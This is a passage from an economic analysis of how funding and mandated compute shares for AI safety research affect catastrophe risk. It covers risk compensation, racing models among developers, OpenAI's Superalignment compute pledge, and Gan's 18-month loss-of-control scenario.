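A pass-through of 0.8, the illustrative value in the one-line formula, would require an s of 9, which is a very steep decline. A funder who expects pass-through to be 0.8 is therefore probably assuming that something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits performance. If risk rises with some other power of P above 1, the size of the pass-through changes but its sign does not, so it is still positive whenever s is above 1.

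A developer with a larger L chooses a less capable system but responds to better safety technology in the same proportion. A reckless developer may already have released the most capable system it can build, in which case all of the improvement lowers risk. If the pass-through is zero, the research still has value because users get a better system at the same risk, but a funder who cares only about hazard gains nothing.

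The model assumes that the developer knows how good its safety technology is. Suppose a developer with a proportional benefit believes that B is 20,000 when it is really 10,000. It sets P at 20, expecting a risk of 2 percent, but the actual risk is 4 percent. If researchers show the developer its mistake, it lowers P back to 10 and the risk falls to 1 percent. So where better safety technology would increase risk, evidence of danger can be very valuable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* recommends producing such evidence when a developer shares one's values but underestimates the risk.

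Pressure from regulators or employees can greatly change pass-through. If a regulator enforces a ceiling on risk, a developer at the ceiling can use a better safety method to raise performance until risk returns to the ceiling. Pass-through is then zero unless the regulator lowers the ceiling. If employees can instead make a company give up a fixed amount of usefulness for safety, a better method produces more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

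Redwood Research doubts that an effective ceiling on risk is likely, because governments that accepted Redwood's risk estimates would take far more drastic action. It also warns that companies under pressure from regulators or the public will choose the safety measures that satisfy those groups, so the most effective method may go unused even if it is cheap. This is a serious limitation of the P²/B model, in which every improvement in safety technology is applied to the system.

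### Evidence on risk compensation

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation, and they have studied it in drivers since Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper on American car safety rules. From the late 1960s, new cars had to have seat belts and other protective features. Peltzman projected the death rate from earlier trends and found the actual rate was no lower, which would mean a pass-through of about zero. Car occupants were less likely to die in a given accident, but accidents became more common and pedestrians seemed to suffer more of the harm.

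Later evidence on seat belts is more encouraging. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. They found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths among car occupants, and found no significant sign that drivers became more dangerous to other people. But Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer.

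The difference makes sense, because a racing driver can win by taking a risk, while a commuter gains only a few minutes and has to obey speed limits. AI developers are probably more like racing drivers. They also impose more of the danger on other people than drivers do.

### Adding rivals

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of fixed value V, such as a dominant position in the market. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance. Each causes a disaster with probability P²/B, and any disaster costs both of them L. If the two are otherwise alike, each chooses a P for which

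P² = V × B / (8 × L)

The total risk, 2P²/B, is then V / (4 × L), which doesn't depend on B. Better safety technology therefore makes both systems more powerful without reducing the total risk. Adding a third developer raises the total risk by a third, to V / (3 × L).

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a more general model of this kind. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, describes a curve that gives the highest performance possible at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety moves the curve outwards, so a system with the same performance becomes safer. But companies may accept more risk to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole improvement.

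In the model, a breakthrough can even increase total risk, but only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

Companies can't offset a safety improvement by building more powerful systems if further performance is too expensive, as in the last row of the table. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety and already build the most powerful systems they can. With more cautious companies, a small improvement may achieve nothing, but one large enough to bring them to their performance limit lowers risk. The model assumes that safety research can't move this limit, which is its weakest point for a funder. If the research has capability spillovers, the limit rises and some risk compensation returns.

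Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study which developers an outsider should subsidise. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

odds = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

where A is how productive safety work is and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance itself grows with the compute devoted to it, to the power β, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

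When developers are identical, making compute cheaper for all of them improves safety only if θ is below α / β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. If a developer then doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but fall by 16 percent when θ is 1.5.

A modest subsidy to one developer can increase risk, but a very large one brings the chance of disaster close to zero. Rivals can then barely compete, so the subsidised developer no longer has to hurry and can do plenty of safety work. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, a modest subsidy is better given to the more productive developer than to the weaker one. If this trade-off between safety and performance is steep enough, it is best to subsidise neither.

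Which developer it is best to help depends on why one is more cautious than the other. When only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, it is better to help that developer. But if the two differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less cautious one is often better, because the subsidy relieves the pressure on it to cut corners and its cautious rival won't cut many corners to keep up.

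These subsidies are for compute in general, but a grant reserved for safety can have the same effect. If a developer would have spent $50 million on safety anyway, a $50 million safety grant lets it spend its own $50 million on something else. The main weakness of the analysis is that Jensen and colleagues did not prove their claims, but checked them by solving the model at many chosen parameter values. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that the prize has a fixed value, so it may not hold if developers value a more capable system for its own sake.

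In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the effect of extra resources depends on the number of competitors. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays success. When the same total is divided among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed.

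Below a critical number of firms, each expects to benefit if it builds AGI. Above that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer anyway if a rival's AGI caused a catastrophe. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe reverses at the critical number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers behind this analysis work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. A grant that only saves developers money could therefore lower the risk from AGI in a market with few developers and raise it in a crowded one.

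In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too. The model treats speed and safety as alternatives, so it leaves out dual-use research that advances both. It also assumes that each firm makes a single decision and can't respond to later events. The critical number for the real AI industry is unknown.

Rivalry between developers can slow deployment as well as speed it up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experience. But the advantage of being first can also lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar.

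### Racing and pacing over time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the level that current safety can handle. Once either firm exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

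Firms can race, which means always advancing at full speed. They can also pace, which broadly means that the leader waits for safety and for its rival to catch up, and both then advance at speed g. A firm's own capabilities raise its profits at rate α, and its rival's capabilities lower them at the smaller rate β. If the hazard above the safe level is constant, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

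lower cut-off = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cut-off = (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cut-off, the firms can't sustain pacing because either would gain by switching to racing. Above the upper cut-off, they can't sustain racing because either would gain by slowing down, even if its rival kept racing. Between the two, each firm does best by copying the other, so they can sustain either pacing or racing. The next table uses an α of 2, a β of 1 and a hazard of 0.3.

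| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Possible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

In this model, faster safety progress encourages restraint, the opposite of risk compensation, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. But research that only reduces the hazard of racing ahead of safety can lead firms to race. When the rate of safety progress, g, is 0.5 and the hazard is 1.1, firms can keep pace with safety and face no hazard. If research lowers the hazard to 0.4 without raising g, firms can no longer sustain that restraint, so they race and the hazard they face rises from 0 to 0.4.

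Faster safety progress also doesn't necessarily end a race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to how far the leading firm is above the safe level. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms, racing takes them above that level slowly and stays fairly safe for a long time. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing can persist when g is 0.5 if the hazard grows by up to about 7.5 for each unit above the safe level. That limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1. Firms may therefore keep racing even when both would earn more by pacing.

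The model's biggest weakness for a funder is that it treats the speed of safety progress as fixed and external. It therefore leaves out the possibility that firms cut their own safety research when someone else pays for it, or that safety research advances capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) links funding to the race through a regulator that helps developers share resources, taxes them according to how much the sharing speeds up progress, and spends the revenue on alignment research. The scheme can end the dangerous part of the race in finite time if this research does not advance capabilities. If it does, expanding the regulator's capacity does not restore the scheme's advantage.

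Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that firms see each other's progress only when a system is deployed, some time after it is developed. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. A funder could therefore lower hazard by paying for research on ways to verify what developers are building internally, even if that research makes no individual system safer.

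## What a fixed share for safety achieves while capabilities grow

Outside funding can tempt a developer to cut its own safety research. A rule that reserves a minimum share of the developer's resources for safety limits how far it can cut. The amount reserved also grows with the developer's resources, while a grant stays the same size. But capabilities also grow, and a constant share for safety may not keep up.

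### Pledges and proposals

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to that amount. About six people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in less than a year. In 2026 Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

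The promise would have been hard to check anyway. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the first reading would give the team 20,000 chips throughout and the second 5,000. If the company's compute then doubled every six months, 20,000 chips would be 1.25 percent of the total after two years.

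The 25 percent minimum that the AI Futures Project proposes wouldn't shrink in this way, because it applies to whatever compute a company has at the time. Auditors would check that the company publishes the results and code of everything it runs on this compute, with some approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. They wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals.

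However, researchers might avoid using the company's production code so that it doesn't leak, and this could make their safety work less relevant. Publication would also spread any capability spillover to the whole industry. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to work out such details in pilots with a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of research and development budgets to go to safety, which is less demanding than it sounds next to these figures because those budgets exclude the compute used to serve customers. The developer in Gan's scenario uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. A third of its research compute would be about 18 percent of all its compute.

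### The level of hazard and its trend

Jones's equation for new knowledge, δ × L^λ × A^φ, shows what a constant share does in the long run. Suppose the total number of researchers grows by n percent a year and a constant share of them work on safety. If φ is below 1, the growth of safety knowledge settles at

growth of knowledge = λ × n / (1 − φ)

The safety share does not appear in this formula. With λ at 0.75, φ at −0.5 and 10 percent more researchers each year, safety knowledge grows by 5 percent a year whether the share is 5 percent or 50. Doubling the share makes knowledge grow faster until the field has 41 percent more knowledge than it would otherwise have had. Growth then returns to 5 percent a year.

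The same applies to capability knowledge, so the trend in hazard depends on how strongly hazard responds to each kind of knowledge. In the one-line formula, η is the response to capability research and ε is the response to safety research. If both kinds of research double, hazard changes by a factor of 2^(η − ε). Doubling the safety share, using compute taken from customers, lowers hazard once, by a factor of 2^ε. The table uses ε = 0.5.

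| Capability elasticity (η) | Change in hazard each time all research doubles | How long a doubled safety share keeps hazard below its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −7% | Always |
| 0.5 | None | Always |
| 0.6 | +7% | 5 doublings |
| 0.75 | +19% | 2 doublings |
| 1 | +41% | 1 doubling |

If research doubles every six months, as compute does in Gan's scenario, doubling the share gains two and a half years when η is 0.6 and only six months when η is 1. That extra time could still be very valuable if people use it well, but it doesn't solve the problem.

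When η is 0.6, the share would have to rise by about 15 percent with every doubling to hold hazard steady. A share that started at 5 percent would reach 20 percent after ten doublings and 80 percent after twenty. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, a regulator trying to hold hazard steady would eventually have to slow capability research.

Even a steady hazard adds up to a high risk over time. At 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one serious harm within ten years is 70 percent. If the hazard instead started at 1 percent and fell by a twentieth every month, the chance would never exceed 18 percent. To keep the total risk limited, safety knowledge has to grow faster than the danger.

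### How much a society would choose to spend

Several models by growth economists favour giving safety a rising share of a society's resources. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, while survival matters slightly more because their lives are more comfortable.

Suppose a year of life with consumption c is worth 1 − 1/c. Someone who consumes 10 would give up about 9 percent of it to raise their chance of surviving the year by one percentage point. If they consumed 20, they would give up about 19 percent. As it grew richer, a society of such people would move more of its research into saving lives, and growth in consumption would slow. In some versions of the model, it is best for growth to stop altogether.

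Aschenbrenner (2020), in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this reasoning to technologies that could destroy civilisation. In the model, scientists work on either consumption or safety technology. For moderate parameter values, the hazard first rises, because society is advanced enough to be dangerous but not yet rich enough to pay for safety, and later falls as more scientists move into safety. Civilisation can survive this way even if keeping a constant share of scientists in safety would lead to disaster. But if the danger responds far more strongly to technology than to safety research, even a rising share comes too late to prevent disaster.

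The later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner is mostly about how fast technology as a whole should advance, rather than how to divide research between safety and capabilities. A result in favour of faster technology therefore doesn't imply that a regulator should set a low safety share.

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. At the best level of spending, another dollar is worth as much in extra survival as in consumption, so

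spending on safety / consumption = ε × remaining risk × value of survival

Here ε is the percentage fall in this year's risk from 1 percent more safety spending, and the value of survival is measured in years of consumption. If people value a life at $10 million and consume $50,000 a year, survival is worth 200 years of consumption. If the remaining risk is 1 percent a year and ε is 0.1, safety spending should be 20 percent of consumption. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, safety spending should be 2 percent.

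Even 2 percent would be several hundred billion dollars a year in the United States, hundreds of times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. A field with a few thousand qualified people could not use that much money well. ε would fall sharply long before spending reached that level, so a high value of life doesn't by itself justify a very large budget.

### An 18-month scenario

The growth models cover decades or centuries, whereas Gan models one developer over the 18 months in which its AI systems go from automating all coding to surpassing the best human experts. In this model, capability progress depends on the square root of the compute for capability research, and an AI system at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as one at the beginning. If the starting shares of compute stay fixed, the chance of losing control of AI during the period is 75 percent.

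At any moment,

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger each month from using models at the current level, and k is the danger of each step up to a more capable model. Both h and k rise with capability. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. It grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%))

At a 5 percent share, safety research takes eight months to halve the hazard. Half of what the developer learns in that time comes from studying models already in use, which requires no dedicated compute. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

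In the table, capability research keeps 50 percent of compute and customers give up the rest. Lost services are given as a share of what customers would have received over the 18 months. Gan reports the results for 5 and 14.8 percent, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

| Safety share | Speed of learning | Chance of catastrophe | Fall in cumulative hazard | Lost services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
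| 5% | 1.00 | 75.0% | none | none |
| 10% | 1.21 | 65% | 24% | 6% |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 57.7% | 38% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 51% | 48% | 18% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 46% | 56% | 25% |
| 33.3% | 1.79 | 39% | 64% | 39% |

Cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard). Cumulative hazard is the better measure of what safety research achieves here, because when the chance of catastrophe is close to 100 percent, even a large drop in hazard barely changes it. Raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent almost triples safety compute and lowers cumulative hazard by 38 percent. This is equivalent to an ε of about 0.44, close to the illustrative 0.5 in the one-line formula.

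When the safety share rises to 14.8 percent, customers lose 22 percent of their chips but only 11.5 percent of the value of their services, because Gan values services by the square root of compute. This assumes that customers give up their least valuable uses first.

In Gan's model, unlike Jones's equation, learning depends on the safety share and not on the amount of compute, so the safety team learns no faster when its compute doubles but its share stays the same. But a higher share makes hazard fall faster for as long as the share stays higher, instead of lowering hazard once. This difference may not matter much over 18 months, but extending the table to a decade would be a mistake.

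In one variant, the half of learning that needs compute also grows with the square root of total compute. The chance of catastrophe is then 59 percent at a 5 percent share and 35 percent at a 14.5 percent share. A constant share is worth more if large experiments teach safety researchers things that small ones can't.

### Early or late

Gan finds that a safety share does more good if it starts high and then falls than if it stays constant. Under the best rule of this kind, more than a third of compute goes to safety at first, and the share falls in steps to 5 percent by the halfway point of the capability scale, at about month 15. The chance of catastrophe is then 51 percent, compared with 57.7 percent under a constant share for which customers lose the same amount of services.

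A much simpler rule achieves most of the gain. It puts 25.8 percent of compute into safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the remaining six, which gives a 52.1 percent chance of catastrophe. It uses about 5 percent less safety compute in total than the constant share of 14.8 percent, because the developer has far fewer chips at the beginning. Knowledge gained early also protects against later hazards, and in this scenario three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. By the same reasoning, a promise to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would be worth much less than a promise to deliver it in the first.

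The recommended share for safety rises in the growth models and falls in Gan's, partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends once the most capable models exist and remain under control, so new safety knowledge has no further use. Customers in Gan's model also value a given improvement in services equally at every date, while people in the growth models care less about additional consumption as they get richer.

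The AI Futures Project objects to a constant limit on capability research because most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather gain time later, when smarter models could help with alignment. In Gan's equations, halving capability research from 50 to 25 percent of compute delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, but 3.7 of those months come in the first half of the capability scale.

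So the two disagree mainly about how quickly safety research becomes more productive. Gan's main scenario holds that productivity constant, and a threefold rise over the period would not reverse the case for starting high. A tenfold rise might, and cheap automated researchers could plausibly produce one for faults that have good tests.

The AI Futures Project also gives a practical reason to start low. It wants to begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, to find out whether the compute produces safety progress, and raise it afterwards. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who spent the first year on such a trial would miss the most valuable time, which is a strong argument for running the trial before AI can automate its own development.

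### Who gives up the compute

When extra safety compute comes from capability research instead of customers, models reach each capability level later, so safety knowledge has longer to build up before each dangerous step. But the developer also spends more months using models at each level, which raises hazard. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra time for learning matters more, and a percentage point taken from capability research lowers hazard by 25 percent more than one taken from customers. Taking that point from capability research also delays the end of the period by about three days.

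Taking compute for safety from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it is finished. The better choice depends on how many of those chips could serve customers immediately.

| Customers' share of compute after the period | Hazard reduction per unit of lost service, customers pay | Hazard reduction per unit of lost service, capability research pays |
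|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the released chips serve them) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of the released chips serve them) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers can use none of the released chips, the best constant rule takes all the extra safety compute from capability research. Under this rule, capability research gets 40.7 percent of compute, safety gets 14.3 percent and customers get 45 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 54.8 percent.

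The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how the developer already divides its compute. If capability research uses more than 64 percent, taking some of it away causes little delay, so the extra safety compute should come from capability research regardless of what happens to the released chips. Anthropic's registration statement implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from slowing capability research. But the remaining 73 percent or more includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

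Moving compute from capability research to safety can also increase hazard. Suppose that using models at their present level carries a hazard of 2 percent a month, and the developer would normally spend five months at that level. If moving the compute stretches this to six months and nobody learns anything about safety, cumulative hazard at that level rises from 10 to 12 percent. If the compute had come from customers instead, the research would have wasted money but left the hazard unchanged.

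A useless safety programme is not enough to cause this failure. If the developer learns nothing from the extra compute but still learns from its existing safety work, slower progress gives it more time to learn and can lower hazard on balance. Even at a tenth of the productivity Gan assumes, taking compute from either source reduces hazard, although at that level taking it from customers is more effective. The failure also depends on danger that builds up over time. If all the danger came from moving to more capable models, going slowly would add none.

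### Spillovers under a fixed share

Gan also considers what happens if safety compute advances capabilities at a spillover rate, χ, of 0.2. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, safety research gets 9.5 percentage points more compute than at the start, which advances capabilities as much as 1.9 points of capability research. By Gan's equations, progress becomes about 2 percent faster and the period ends roughly six days earlier. The chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent.

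Those six days have a larger effect on customers than on hazard. Customers get better models earlier, along with the chips that capability research no longer requires. By the end of the period there are eight times as many chips as at the start, and models are far more useful, so even a few days are valuable. If customers can use all the released chips, the gain makes up for roughly a third of the services they lose because of the larger safety share.

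A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore require a larger safety share and still keep a promise to limit customers' losses to 11.5 percent. The best constant rule would then lower the chance of catastrophe to about 53 percent. This argument counts the earlier arrival of powerful models as a benefit, so someone who sees no social value in earlier capabilities would not accept it.

The effect on hazard is small partly because capability research still has half of all compute. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, which leave capability research only 5 percent, Gan's equations give the following approximate results.

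| Spillover rate (χ) | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 months | 12% |
| 0.2 | 28 months | 19% |

Both results are far better than 75 percent, mainly because capability research has so little compute. But the same spillover rate that raised the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point now raises it by about seven. A stricter limit on capability research makes it more important to know what safety teams are contributing to capabilities. The version without spillovers would also exceed Gan's 12-month limit on any delay, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

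### Judgements behind the numbers

None of these probabilities is an estimate from data. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan assumes the division of compute, the returns to safety research and the timing of the danger.

Gan's value for the productivity of safety research also comes from a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that a regime of independent risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and chooses the productivity that produces it. The finding that a larger share lowers hazard considerably therefore assumes that a year of safety research lowers the risk by that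 much, so it isn't evidence that safety research works.

The next table compares safety shares of 5 percent and 14.5 percent under different assumptions. Gan keeps the underlying danger the same in each case, so assuming that safety research is less productive also makes the starting position worse.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe at 5% | Chance of catastrophe at 14.5% | Fall in cumulative hazard |
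|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| Safety research half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Safety research one and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |
| Early knowledge loses half its effect by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 29% |
| Some danger continues after the period | 95.6% | 84.7% | 40% |

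If safety research is a quarter as productive, the equivalent safety elasticity falls from 0.44 to about 0.11, and almost tripling safety compute lowers cumulative hazard by only an eighth. The starting probability matters less here. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, and everything else about safety research stays the same, a share of 14.8 percent lowers the probability to 16 percent, and the best early-heavy rule lowers it to 14 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by the same proportions as before.

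The model also assumes that one developer obeys the rule and that a regulator can tell the three uses of compute apart. It accounts for rivals only through the limit on delays, and they never respond to what the developer does. A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds competition between three developers. Requiring each of them to put 25 percent of compute into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share, a single developer that kept capability research at 50 percent would lower it to about 46 percent. The difference is presumably due to risk compensation, in which developers put more compute into capabilities because safety research has made speed less dangerous. This cancels about a fifth of the fall in cumulative hazard that the safety share would otherwise produce.

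A common limit on capability research does far better in the companion model, reducing the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent even though safety keeps its original 5 percent share. The developers take 69 months instead of 18, so safety knowledge has longer to build up. But they would have to keep to the limit for almost six years without a developer outside the agreement overtaking them.
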